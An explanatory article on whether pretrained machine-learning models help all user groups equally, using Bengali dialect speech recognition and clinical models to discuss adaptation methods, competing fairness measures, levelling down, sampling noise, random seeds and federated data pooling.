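# Do pretrained models help all groups of users equally?

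## Pretrained models and the groups of people they serve

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model trained on a large, general dataset before it is used for a particular task. Hospitals, firms and private users then adapt the same model to their own purposes, which saves them the cost of building one from scratch. Most current systems for text, images and speech are built on pretrained models. The people who use them differ in language, accent, health and wealth, and some are represented far more in the training data than others. A model can therefore improve a great deal on average while some people benefit little or are even worse off.

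Speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, illustrates the issue clearly. A hypothetical clinic in Bangladesh wants written records of its consultations. Most of its patients speak standard colloquial Bengali, but others speak the dialects of Tangail, Sylhet or Chittagong. Some clinics already use speech recognition in a similar way. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, reports that health workers in Nigeria use the recogniser to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

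### From pretraining to adaptation

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Keren and colleagues pretrained their network on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. Their procedure cuts each recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices and hides some stretches. For each hidden slice, the network must use only the surrounding sound to pick the true content from a set that also includes 100 incorrect options from the same recording. Over many rounds, the weights come to encode regularities of speech, such as which sounds tend to follow which. The network cannot produce text at this stage, so the team then added a component that outputs letters and trained the whole network on recordings with transcripts.

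Adaptation is any way of fitting such a model to a task. In full fine-tuning, the most thorough method, the clinic continues the training on its own recordings and lets every weight change. Condado and Lobo (2026) warn in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* that this is slow and expensive for large models. It is also prone to overfitting (memorising the examples instead of the pattern behind them) when only a few hours of speech exist.

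Another option, which takes less computation, is to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a sound into an output. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies this as a second step after ordinary fine-tuning, to try to raise accuracy for the worst-served group. In one of its photo datasets, blond men are the rare case. A new last layer can only use distinctions that the earlier layers preserve, so it can't separate two sounds that differ in a dialect if those layers have merged them. Even full fine-tuning may leave much of this inherited structure in place. In the experiments of *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), the distances between groups inside the network stayed close to those in the pretrained model, and they predicted how strongly a group's results depended on the mix of groups in the fine-tuning data.

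*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The method freezes one of the network's weight matrices, W₀, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 8, that means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The clinic could keep one recogniser and a small add-on file per dialect.

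Condado, who has cerebral palsy and a speech disorder, adapted Whisper, OpenAI's pretrained speech recogniser, to his own speech. He recorded 765 samples, about three hours and twenty minutes in total, and used LoRA to train the model on a desktop computer. Recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On 100 new sentences, this rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for the larger version of Whisper and from 49.2% to 17.0% for the smaller one.

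Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user supplies a few recordings with their transcripts before the recording to be transcribed, and the model conditions its output on them. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (2026) found that the models it tested could do this without extra training. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve examples, roughly 50 seconds of speech, cut the word error of a Microsoft model by a fifth on average.

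### Groups, agents and their data

A group is a set of people whose data share a distribution that differs from other people's. The distribution describes which inputs occur, how often, and with what outcomes. An agent is a single party with its own data and goals, such as the clinic, a hospital chain, or one user like Condado. An agent need not correspond to a single group. The clinic serves several, and if it picks the adaptation with the fewest errors over all its patients, that adaptation may well serve its Chittagong speakers badly.

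*Unraveling the Interconnected Axes of Heterogeneity in Machine Learning* (Molamohammadi, Le Roux and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the ways such distributions differ, and most of them occur in Bengali. For *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 78 hours of speech from 394 people in ten regions of Bangladesh. Sylheti speakers pronounce a standard *k* with a puff of breath or as a rasp at the back of the mouth, a difference in inputs that statisticians call covariate shift.

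The relation between input and outcome can also differ between groups. Chittagong speakers say *maf* for the standard *map*, "measure", while in standard Bengali *maf* means "pardon". If the clinic keeps its records in the standard language, the correct transcription of *maf* depends on who is speaking, and a model can't learn this from standard speech alone. Molamohammadi and colleagues add differences in measurement, such as recording on a phone in a noisy ward rather than with a good microphone, and in annotation, when transcribers from different backgrounds label the same thing differently.

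Languages also differ in how much training data they have. Of the languages that Keren and colleagues evaluated, 249 had more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech and 546 had fewer than ten. Agents also have unequal money and expertise, which determine whether they can do more than prompt a model.

### Why average error favours the larger group

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss over all the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the population as a mixture in which group k supplies a share αₖ of the data and suffers an expected loss Rₖ. Training then minimises

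R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₖRₖ.

Each group counts toward the total error in proportion to its share of the speakers. With nine standard speakers to every Chittagong speaker, cutting the standard speakers' error by one point lowers the total as much as cutting the Chittagong speakers' error by nine points.

The same paper illustrates the effect with a toy model that outputs a single number, θ. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. If the groups are the same size, the best choice is θ = 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If the first group makes up 90% of the total, the best choice moves to θ = −0.8, where the large group has a loss of 0.04 and the small group 3.24. The average loss there is 0.36, compared with 1 at θ = 0, so this is a clear improvement by the standard of the training objective.

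Hashimoto and colleagues also worked out what happens when badly served users leave. Those users stop supplying data, so their group's share shrinks and the next version of the model fits the group worse. In the toy case, if the fraction of users who stay falls exponentially with their loss, an equal split between the groups is unstable. A small imbalance grows, and at the only other equilibria the model fits just one group.

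Real networks have many parameters, not just one, so a large recogniser can treat speakers differently if it can tell them apart, and then the groups compete less. Keren and colleagues tested how much the weighting matters by changing how often training draws on each language. When they pooled all the data, so that big languages dominated, languages with little data had a character error (the same measure as word error, counted in letters) of 26.4%. When they drew on every data source and every language equally, it fell to 21.1%, and error for languages with much data also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.3%. But on a separate test of eight well-resourced languages, error rose from 3.2% to 3.9%, and noisy recordings did worse than under milder rebalancing, so the team settled on a compromise.

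### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Dipto and colleagues used their dialect recordings to fine-tune a Whisper-based recogniser that had won a competition on standard Bengali. Results for five of the ten dialects are enough to show the pattern.

| Dialect | Training speech | Test vocabulary absent from a standard corpus | Word error before | Word error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 4 h 54 min | 23% | 49% | 36% |
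| Barishal | 3 h 45 min | 45% | 81% | 67% |
| Sylhet | 13 h 34 min | 50% | 87% | 75% |
| Kishoreganj | 7 h 42 min | 47% | 92% | 86% |
| Chittagong | 6 h 35 min | 63% | 93% | 85% |

A group's gain from a pretrained model is the drop in error from its baseline, which is what the group would have had without the model. All ten dialects improved here, but the comparison is between two versions of a pretrained model, so it measures only what the adaptation added. For the clinic, the true baseline might be a recogniser trained from scratch on Bengali alone, or a nurse taking notes by hand. Controlled experiments are the best way to measure the gain, because they can run the same test on the same people with and without pretraining. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers. Networks that started from weights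 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, beat networks trained from scratch overall and harmed no subgroup.

Pretraining does not always narrow the gap between groups, meaning the difference in their results under the same model. In the Bengali data, the gap between Tangail and Chittagong grew from 44 points to 49, although both dialects improved. In the image study, pretraining likewise did not consistently narrow gaps, even though the worst-served groups benefited. A narrower gap is not in itself an improvement, since it can also result from the better-served group getting worse.

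Audits of released speech recognisers have found gaps between groups of users. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, ran eight recognisers on 162 recorded interviews from an Indian psychiatric hospital. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test with fourteen English accents, found large differences between the best- and worst-served accents even for models that performed well on average. Neither audit includes a baseline without pretraining, so neither shows whether pretraining helped some groups more than others. Kannada speakers may have gained more from it than English speakers did, or less, despite their higher error rate.

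Error counts are a poor guide to whether the people affected end up better off. Condado and Lobo point out that a transcript with "I scream" for "ice cream" contains two word errors, which vanish once a synthetic voice reads it aloud. A single error can also reverse a sentence's meaning. In the Chittagong dialect the negating word often comes before the verb instead of after it, and a recogniser that drops this short word turns "I do not take the tablets" into "I take the tablets". Whether that harms the patient depends on whether the doctor reads the record, notices, and acts on it. Condado now uses his adapted recogniser to order coffee and to explain research to people who cannot follow his speech. This is better evidence of his welfare than the fall in word error, though he is one person and built the system.

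Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person. Researchers can estimate how prediction errors affect utility by simulating decisions, but they have to assume a rule for how people act on the predictions. Field trials measure outcomes directly by giving only some people access to a system, but they usually compare AI with no AI, so they seldom isolate the effect of pretraining. Mathematical theory can address all three questions by proving who must gain, and by how much, if the data and the training have certain properties.

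### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect pretraining to help most where local data are scarce, based on an old argument in statistics. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) expresses what a model should learn about unit r, such as a patient, a site or a dialect, as θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ, where θ₀ is shared across units and δᵣ is the local departure. Someone with only ten sentences of a rare dialect can't estimate θᵣ from those alone, and so has the most to gain from a good estimate of θ₀. With thousands of hours of standard Bengali, θᵣ can be estimated directly from the recordings, and there is little need for anyone else's data.

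There is solid evidence that pretrained models can help speakers of languages with very little transcribed speech. Keren and colleagues withheld 32 languages from training and supplied ten transcribed examples in the prompt. Character error on those languages was 14.4%, against 26.3% for the best comparison model without examples. Ten sentences are too few to train a recogniser from scratch. Training one model on several dialects also seems to sacrifice little accuracy in some settings. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that one model for all its Arabic dialects performed nearly as well as separate models for each.

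A model built mostly on majority data may instead help the majority most. The shared part θ₀ is an estimate, and training to minimize average error pulls it towards the groups that supplied most of the data. It then fits a group with a large δᵣ poorly. At worst, this causes negative transfer, where data or a model from elsewhere makes performance on the group worse. *Dialect Matters* (2026), a study of Indian language varieties, found that adding speech from large standard languages did not reliably help with dialects. A small amount of dialect speech often worked as well as, or better than, a larger amount from a closely related standard language.

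The prompting results of Roll and colleagues partly support each side. Error fell by 39% for Indian speakers of English and by 22% for Americans, who started with fewer errors. But it fell by only 5% for Vietnamese speakers, who had the highest error of the non-native groups, and rose slightly for Mandarin speakers. These figures are all uncertain because each variety had only a handful of speakers.

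I think much of the disagreement comes from confusing two properties of a group: how little data it has, and how far its data are from what the model already encodes. The scarcity argument depends on that distance being modest, and the majority argument depends on it being large. In the Bengali experiment, Barishal had the least training speech of any dialect and still improved by 14 points, while Chittagong had nearly twice as much and improved by 8. Chittagong also has the largest share of vocabulary not found in standard Bengali, which fits the idea that distance matters more than quantity. Kishoreganj fits less well, because its vocabulary is about as unfamiliar as Barishal's and it had twice as much training speech, but it improved by only 6 points.

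## How unequal improvement is measured

In the Bengali experiment, the word error rate fell by 14 points for Barishal speakers and by 13 for Tangail speakers. But Barishal speakers started with a much higher rate, so their relative drop was 17%, compared with 27% for Tangail speakers. Both calculations are correct, but they use different definitions of improvement, and researchers have at least half a dozen such definitions.

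### A worked example

Suppose the clinic compares two recognisers on short recordings and counts a recording as an error if the transcript contains any mistake. Group A makes up 80% of its patients and group B the other 20%. The baseline, a recogniser trained from scratch, has an error rate of 20% for A and 40% for B. The pretrained model has an error rate of 10% for A and 28% for B. In the table, bₖ is group k's error rate under the baseline and eₖ is its error rate under the pretrained model.

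| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | bₖ − eₖ | A 10 points, B 12 points |
| Relative error reduction | (bₖ − eₖ) / bₖ | A 50%, B 30% |
| Absolute gap | error of B − error of A | falls from 20 points to 18 |
| Ratio of errors | error of B / error of A | rises from 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Ratio of accuracies | accuracy of B / accuracy of A | rises from 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Worst-group error | largest error of any group | falls from 40% to 28% |
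| No-harm condition | eₖ ≤ bₖ for every group k | met |

B has a larger gain than A, and the gap and the ratio of accuracies both move towards parity. But B's relative error reduction is smaller, and the ratio of errors moves further from parity. The measures conflict less than their number suggests, because some of them are the same comparison in another form. The gap narrows by 2 points, exactly the amount by which B's gain exceeds A's. The ratio of errors rises whenever B's relative reduction is smaller than A's. Here 70% of B's errors and 50% of A's remain, so the ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.0 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 2.8.

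Another option is to divide the gap by the error over all users, as *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) does for speech recognisers. In the example, overall error falls from 24% to 13.6%, so this normalised gap rises from 0.83 to 1.32 even though the gap itself shrinks.

### The value judgement in each measure

Harper, King and colleagues (2010) argue in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* that choosing such a measure is partly a moral decision. One of their cases follows the same pattern as the clinic's. Between 1990 and 2005, yearly deaths from prostate cancer in the United States fell by 24 per 100,000 among Black men and by 13 among white men. The difference between the two death rates shrank from 42.3 to 31.3, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Researchers who looked only at the ratio concluded that inequality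 had grown.

Harper and colleagues argue that relying on the ratio alone implicitly treats equality as the only thing that matters, because the ratio contains no information about how many people die. The absolute gap isn't neutral either, because it gives an avoided error the same weight in every group, however few errors the group had to begin with. *When the technical is also normative* (2022) explains that a relative measure stays the same if everyone's figure changes by the same percentage, while an absolute measure stays the same if everyone's figure changes by the same number of points. Halving the error of both groups in the clinic would leave the ratio at 2.0 and cut the gap to 10 points.

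When things get worse for everyone, the absolute gap between groups can grow while the ratio falls. Harper and colleagues cite obesity among American men, which rose from 13.8% to 24.1% for the less educated and from 8.6% to 17.1% for the more educated between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The gap grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. Preferring ratios therefore doesn't always favour the worse-off group.

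Worst-group error depends only on the group that is served worst, so A's error could rise from 10% to 27% without affecting it. The no-harm condition requires that no group do worse than before, which assumes that the baseline was a fair starting point. A model that cut A's error from 20% to 1% and B's from 40% to 39.9% would meet it.

Researchers must also judge how much each group should count. The average gain in the clinic is 10.4 points if every patient has equal weight, but 11 points if the two groups have equal weight. The choice can matter a great deal when groups differ more in size. Harper and colleagues measured inequality in life expectancy across American counties from around 1970 to around 2000. It rose by 21% on an index that weights all counties equally and fell by 10% on one that weights them by population, though the two indices also differ in other ways. They point out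 that weighting counties equally makes each resident of a small county in Vermont count 500 times as much as each resident of Los Angeles County. But weighting by population makes a disadvantage matter less because few people share it, which is questionable in a study of minorities.

None of these measures includes how much an error harms the person affected, which utility is meant to measure. There is also no neutral measure that could replace them all. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* repeats the usual advice to report both absolute and relative measures. For pretrained models, it would be better still to publish every group's error with and without the model. In the clinic's case that is only four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

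### Why error ratios tend to grow as errors become rare

The ratio of errors can also rise because errors become rarer in both groups, a problem that the lawyer Scanlan has written about since the 1980s and discusses in *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014). Suppose 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail an exam. If the examiners lower the pass mark until only 5% of the advantaged group fail, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, even though nobody's ability has changed and the distance between the groups is the same. Meanwhile, the ratio of the advantaged group's pass rate to the disadvantaged group's falls from 1.27 to 1.09. *Disparities in Socio-Economic Outcomes* (2012) derived this pattern rigorously for groups whose distributions meet a certain ordering condition.

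A better model makes errors rarer for everyone, just as a lower pass mark makes failures rarer. We should therefore expect the ratio between the two groups' error rates to grow somewhat even if the model treats both groups alike. This matters for studies that track such a ratio as models grow (the relative scaling law).

Scanlan also gives an "estimated effect size", the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that would produce the observed rates. It stays constant when only the pass mark moves. For the clinic, it is 0.59 under the baseline and 0.70 under the pretrained model. If it had stayed at 0.59 while A's error fell to 10%, B's error would have fallen to about 24%, for a ratio of 2.4. On this view, any general improvement would have caused about half of the rise in the ratio from 2.0 to 2.8, and the rest reflects a model that suits A better. The calculation assumes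 that the difficulty of recordings follows a bell curve, which is not guaranteed. It does show that the drop in the gap from 20 points to 18 is weak evidence that B is catching up, since gaps also shrink when errors become rare.

### The fair-use test

Sometimes people give something up in exchange for better predictions. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied medical models that use personal attributes such as age, sex or HIV status. They propose a principle called fair use, under which every group that supplies personal data should expect a gain in return. Let h₀ be a generic model trained without the attributes, hₖ the personalised model's predictions for people who report that they belong to group k, and Rₖ the error for people who really belong to it. Fair use requires that

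Rₖ(h₀) − Rₖ(hₖ) ≥ 0 for every group k, and

Rₖ(hⱼ) − Rₖ(hₖ) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups k and j.

The first condition, rationality, requires that no group get worse predictions than it would from the generic model. The second, envy-freeness, requires that no group would get better predictions by pretending to be another one. If either condition fails for a group, its members have a reason to withhold their data or lie. Both are minimum requirements because they allow a gain of zero.

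Extra information usually improves a model's average performance, but it can increase error for some groups. In data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Similar harms appeared on test data.

An invented example from the same paper shows how this can happen. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, and all 24 young women and 27 old men are healthy. The generic model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalised model adds one term for sex and another for age, so it can't represent a risk that depends on the combination of the two. It makes the fewest errors by predicting that everyone except the old men is ill. This reduces the total to 24 errors, but all of them are for young women,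 for whom the generic model made none.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested six clinical datasets with three types of model and three ways of including the attributes. With the most common setup, a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in its error rate on four of the six datasets. No technique avoided violations on every dataset. Training a separate model for each group eliminated them on one dataset but raised error by ten points for older HIV-positive patients on another, presumably because each model has little data to learn from.

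One study examined a model that predicts death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Including sex and race improved overall accuracy, but error rose by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The hospital could easily fix this by giving these two groups predictions from a model that leaves out sex and race.

The test also works for pretrained models with little change. The first condition only needs a different baseline. The second applies when an agent keeps several adaptations of one model. For example, if Chittagong speakers get better transcripts from the add-on file for Sylhet than from the one for Chittagong, something went wrong with the Chittagong file.

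Suriyakumar and colleagues note that fair use "is not an individual-level guarantee". Suppose that 100 people in group B each make one recording, and the baseline gets 40 wrong while the pretrained model gets 28 wrong. The pretrained model may have fixed 12 transcripts and spoiled none, or it may have fixed all 40 and spoiled 28 others, leaving more than a quarter of the group worse off. The group's gain is 12 points either way. Suriyakumar and colleagues also assume that people prefer the more accurate model, which may not hold if the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one, or if people want a particular answer, as loan applicants do.

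Dividing people into finer groups improves measurement only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and each may contain very few people. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) proves a lower bound on the error rate of any statistical test for whether personalisation helps every group. When there are too many attributes for the amount of data, this bound is so high that no test is reliable.

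### Levelling down and the no-harm condition

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group. In the clinic, raising A's error from 10% to 28% would produce a gap of zero and an error ratio of 1. Nobody in B would get a better transcript, and overall error would be 28%, higher than under the original baseline.

Standard methods for closing a gap between groups can make a system worse for the group it serves better, though no developer would do this on purpose. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why with a hypothetical lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can first flag more of the Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. At some point there are too many false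 alarms to flag more patients, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients whose risk is uncertain as low risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers.

This second step follows from how such methods choose a model. Parity requires only that two rates be equal, whether both are high or both are low. Among models with equal rates, the method looks for the most accurate. Changing the uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have uncertain cases, so the most accurate way to reach parity usually moves the groups' rates towards each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. Papers often report only the difference between the groups, which hides the pattern.

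Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one, and narrowed the gap only because the best-served group lost more. They trace this to the size of the networks. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero for every group, and a rule that requires equal training error has nothing left to correct. The gap appears on new images, which the rule does not directly constrain. A method can still improve its fairness score by making the network less accurate overall, since a classifier that answers at random treats all groups equally. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging methods by the worst-served group's error instead. When they generated extra training images for whichever group was doing worst,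 that group's accuracy improved.

The no-harm condition rules out levelling down because it compares each group's error with its own error under a baseline, not with the other group's error. An error of 28% for A would violate the condition, since A's error was 20% under the baseline. But if the baseline is the recogniser trained from scratch, developers could still raise A's error from 10% to 20%, shrinking the gap to 8 points, and meet the condition. The condition rules this out too only if the baseline is the pretrained model before anyone adjusted it for fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* uses a baseline of this kind, a carefully tuned model with no fairness method applied.

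The condition can also be too strict. A model with 21% error for A and 15% for B fails it because A loses one point against the original baseline, even though B gains 25. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing for the worse-served group, not to trades like this one, and they think such losses are rarely justified in practice. They propose setting a minimum standard, such as a share of cancers that the system must catch in every group, and bringing each group up to it. This avoids the baseline problem, but somebody has to decide what the minimum should be.

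### When the best possible model performs unequally

A performance gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed it does. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect model, one that gives the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, will generally perform differently for different groups.

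Their simplest case is covariate shift, in which the groups differ in their characteristics but the same characteristics imply the same risk in every group. Suppose that patients have either mild symptoms, with a 10% chance of disease, or severe symptoms, with a 60% chance. The best prediction is "healthy" for mild symptoms, which is wrong 10% of the time, and "ill" for severe ones, which is wrong 40% of the time. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have severe symptoms, the error is 16% for A and 28% for B. No model that uses only the symptoms can have a lower error for either group. However, these predictions identify 90% of the sick people in B and only 60% of those in A, so by that measure A appears to be the group at a disadvantage.

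A gap of this kind is little evidence of whether the resulting policy is fair. If a hospital treats everyone whose risk is above some threshold, patients with the same symptoms get the same treatment whichever group they belong to. Equalizing the error rates would mean treating some of them differently or predicting worse for one group. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how a decision affects people's outcomes, and that accurate models can still do harm. It may well be unjust that B has more severe symptoms, but a different classifier wouldn't change that.

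They recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual results by group. The evaluator first states a suspected difference between the groups, such as their symptoms. The evaluator then reweights the whole population to match group B's mix of symptoms and compares the error there with B's actual error. In the example both are 28%, so the difference in symptoms explains the gap. If the model misread B's symptoms more often than A's, B's actual error would be higher than the reweighted figure.

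In tests on US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained racial gaps in how well models predicted income better than gaps in how well they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Telling the model a person's race or ethnicity improved its insurance predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that the same characteristics predicted enrolment differently in different groups. Similarly, matching Bengali speakers on sound would not explain errors on *maf*, which has different meanings in Chittagong and in standard Bengali.

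This method can make a bad model look acceptable, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, a model that predicts everyone is healthy has an error of 20% for A and 40% for B. Reweighting by symptoms fully explains this gap too, even though the model is useless. The method also assumes that the data represent the people the model will serve and that the recorded outcomes are unbiased. Where groups get different access to care, both assumptions may be false. A gap still has to be explained before anyone can say whether a better model would close it, but these limits mean that the argument doesn't excuse gaps in general.

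### How small groups inflate measured gaps

Chance alone produces gaps in any test. Suppose 800 people from A and 200 from B test the clinic's baseline, and another 1,000 people in the same proportions test the pretrained model. The margin of error on the change in the gap is then about 10 points in either direction, so the narrowing from 20 points to 18 could easily be noise. Testing both recognisers on the same recordings would reduce the margin.

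With many groups, the noise also pushes measured inequality in one direction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common measures and show it by simulation for the rest. The variance of accuracy across groups is the easiest to follow. If σₖ² is the sampling variance of group k's measured accuracy, then on average

measured variance = true variance + the mean of the σₖ².

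Chance makes a model look more accurate than it is for some groups and less accurate for others, which spreads the results out. In one simulation, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The groups' measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the best and worst groups typically appear almost 30 points apart. An audit of 100 dialects will therefore tend to find a larger gap than an audit of two sexes, even if the model is equally fair in both respects.

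Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the mean σₖ². Error bars need a second correction because they are usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and so adds more noise. In the simulations with equal accuracy, the standard 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts. With both corrections, they contained it more than 99% of the time. The team then tested a model that predicts income from US census records. The standard method found clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model identified. After correction, the data were compatible with no difference. Leaving out small groups would avoid the problem, but it would exclude the people about whom least is known from the audit.

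Small training sets can also make measured gaps between groups unreliable. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained classifiers to identify people's occupations. Most training samples produced models that were worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones, but some samples of 10,000 or 20,000 examples produced the opposite result. At the smallest size, the models predicted "surgeon" only 41 times in the test set.

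### How random seeds change the result

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as the order of the examples. Training with the same data and settings but different seeds produces slightly different models. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) adapted a language model pretrained on medical text to predict deaths and diagnoses from hospital notes, using 1,000 pairs of seeds. Models that were almost equally good overall had very different gaps in performance between ethnic groups.

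Much of this came from the size of the test groups, though. The test set for predicting deaths had 1,860 white patients and 49 Asian patients. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, results for white patients became about as unstable as those for minorities. Choosing a seed that looked fair on one set of patients also helped little, because the resulting model was often no fairer than others on the next set.

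Ginjala and colleagues have better evidence that the models themselves differ. They adapted a pretrained speech model, Granite-Speech, six times on the same 460 hours of English audiobooks, changing only the random seed. On new audiobook recordings, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. When the team enlarged its accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the margin of error from sampling shrank ninefold but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so a larger test set can't remove this source of uncertainty. Most of the spread in the accent ratio reflected differences in overall accuracy, but that was not true of the normalised gap between ethnic groups.

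For Black speakers, the worst-served group in a second test set, error varied by 4.68 points across random seeds, while the usual margin of error for a single model would have spanned 1.76 points. In a balanced comparison, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the normalised ethnic gap. How strongly the model compresses the audio, which the team had expected to matter, accounted for 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for more of the variation than the seed did. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech made the seed matter much less on most measures.

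From this spread, Ginjala and colleagues calculate that the seed alone can make the normalised ethnic gap differ by up to 0.30 between two models, each trained once on the 460 hours. That figure comes from six runs of one type of model in English, and they advise estimating it again for each setting. Most published comparisons of speech recognisers use only one training run per system, which makes such an estimate impossible.

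## What theory predicts about which groups gain

Developers can measure how much each group gained from an existing model, but they would also like to predict which groups will gain from the next one. They can use mathematical theory to do this if its assumptions about the data and training hold. A good starting point is a mathematical model in which every agent estimates a single number, because both opposing expectations about pretraining already appear in it.

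### Pooling data to estimate an average

In federated learning, several agents build a joint model by combining what each has learned from its own data, without sharing the data. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyses when an agent benefits from taking part.

Suppose each hospital wants to estimate its patients' average recovery time, in days, after an operation. Hospital j has records for nⱼ patients, and all the hospitals together have records for N. Within each hospital, recovery times vary around the true average, θⱼ, with variance m (the noise). The true averages vary between hospitals with variance s (the spread). A hospital's error is the expected squared difference between its estimate and θⱼ.

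A hospital that uses only its own records has an error of m/nⱼ, because averaging n independent measurements divides their variance by n. The pooled estimate is the average over all N patients, so hospital i has a weight of nᵢ/N in it. Noise contributes

sum over all i of (nᵢ/N)² × m/nᵢ = m/N

to its error. This is less than m/nⱼ, but there is also a mismatch between hospitals. Without any noise, the pooled estimate would still differ from θⱼ by

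[sum over i other than j of (nᵢ/N)θᵢ] − (1 − nⱼ/N)θⱼ.

The weights in this expression add up to zero, so whatever level the hospitals have in common cancels out. Their true averages vary independently, so the expected square of the difference is s times the sum of the squared weights. Adding the noise gives

pooled error of j = m/N + s[sum over i other than j of (nᵢ/N)² + (1 − nⱼ/N)²].

If m = 10, the spread is 0.2, and two hospitals have 5 and 95 patients, the pooled error for the small hospital is 10/100 + 0.2 × (0.95² + 0.95²) = 0.46.

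| Estimate | Error of the small hospital | Error of the large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Own records only | 2.00 | 0.105 |
| Pooled, s = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.101 |
| Pooled, s = 2 | 3.71 | 0.110 |

Pooling removes more than three quarters of the small hospital's error if the hospitals are similar and nearly doubles it if they are not. The large hospital's error hardly changes in either case. With only two agents, pooling helps both or harms both. It helps both if 2s, the expected squared difference between their true averages, is less than the sum of the errors they would have using only their own data, which is about 2.1 here. The formula also implies that the small hospital's gain or loss is (95/5)² = 361 times the large one's.

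When there are three agents, their interests can conflict. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with m = 10, s = 1 and agents with 5, 5 and 25 samples. Pooling all the samples reduces each small agent's error from 2 to 1.55 but raises the large agent's slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41. Pooling only with each other would reduce the small agents' error further, to 1.5.

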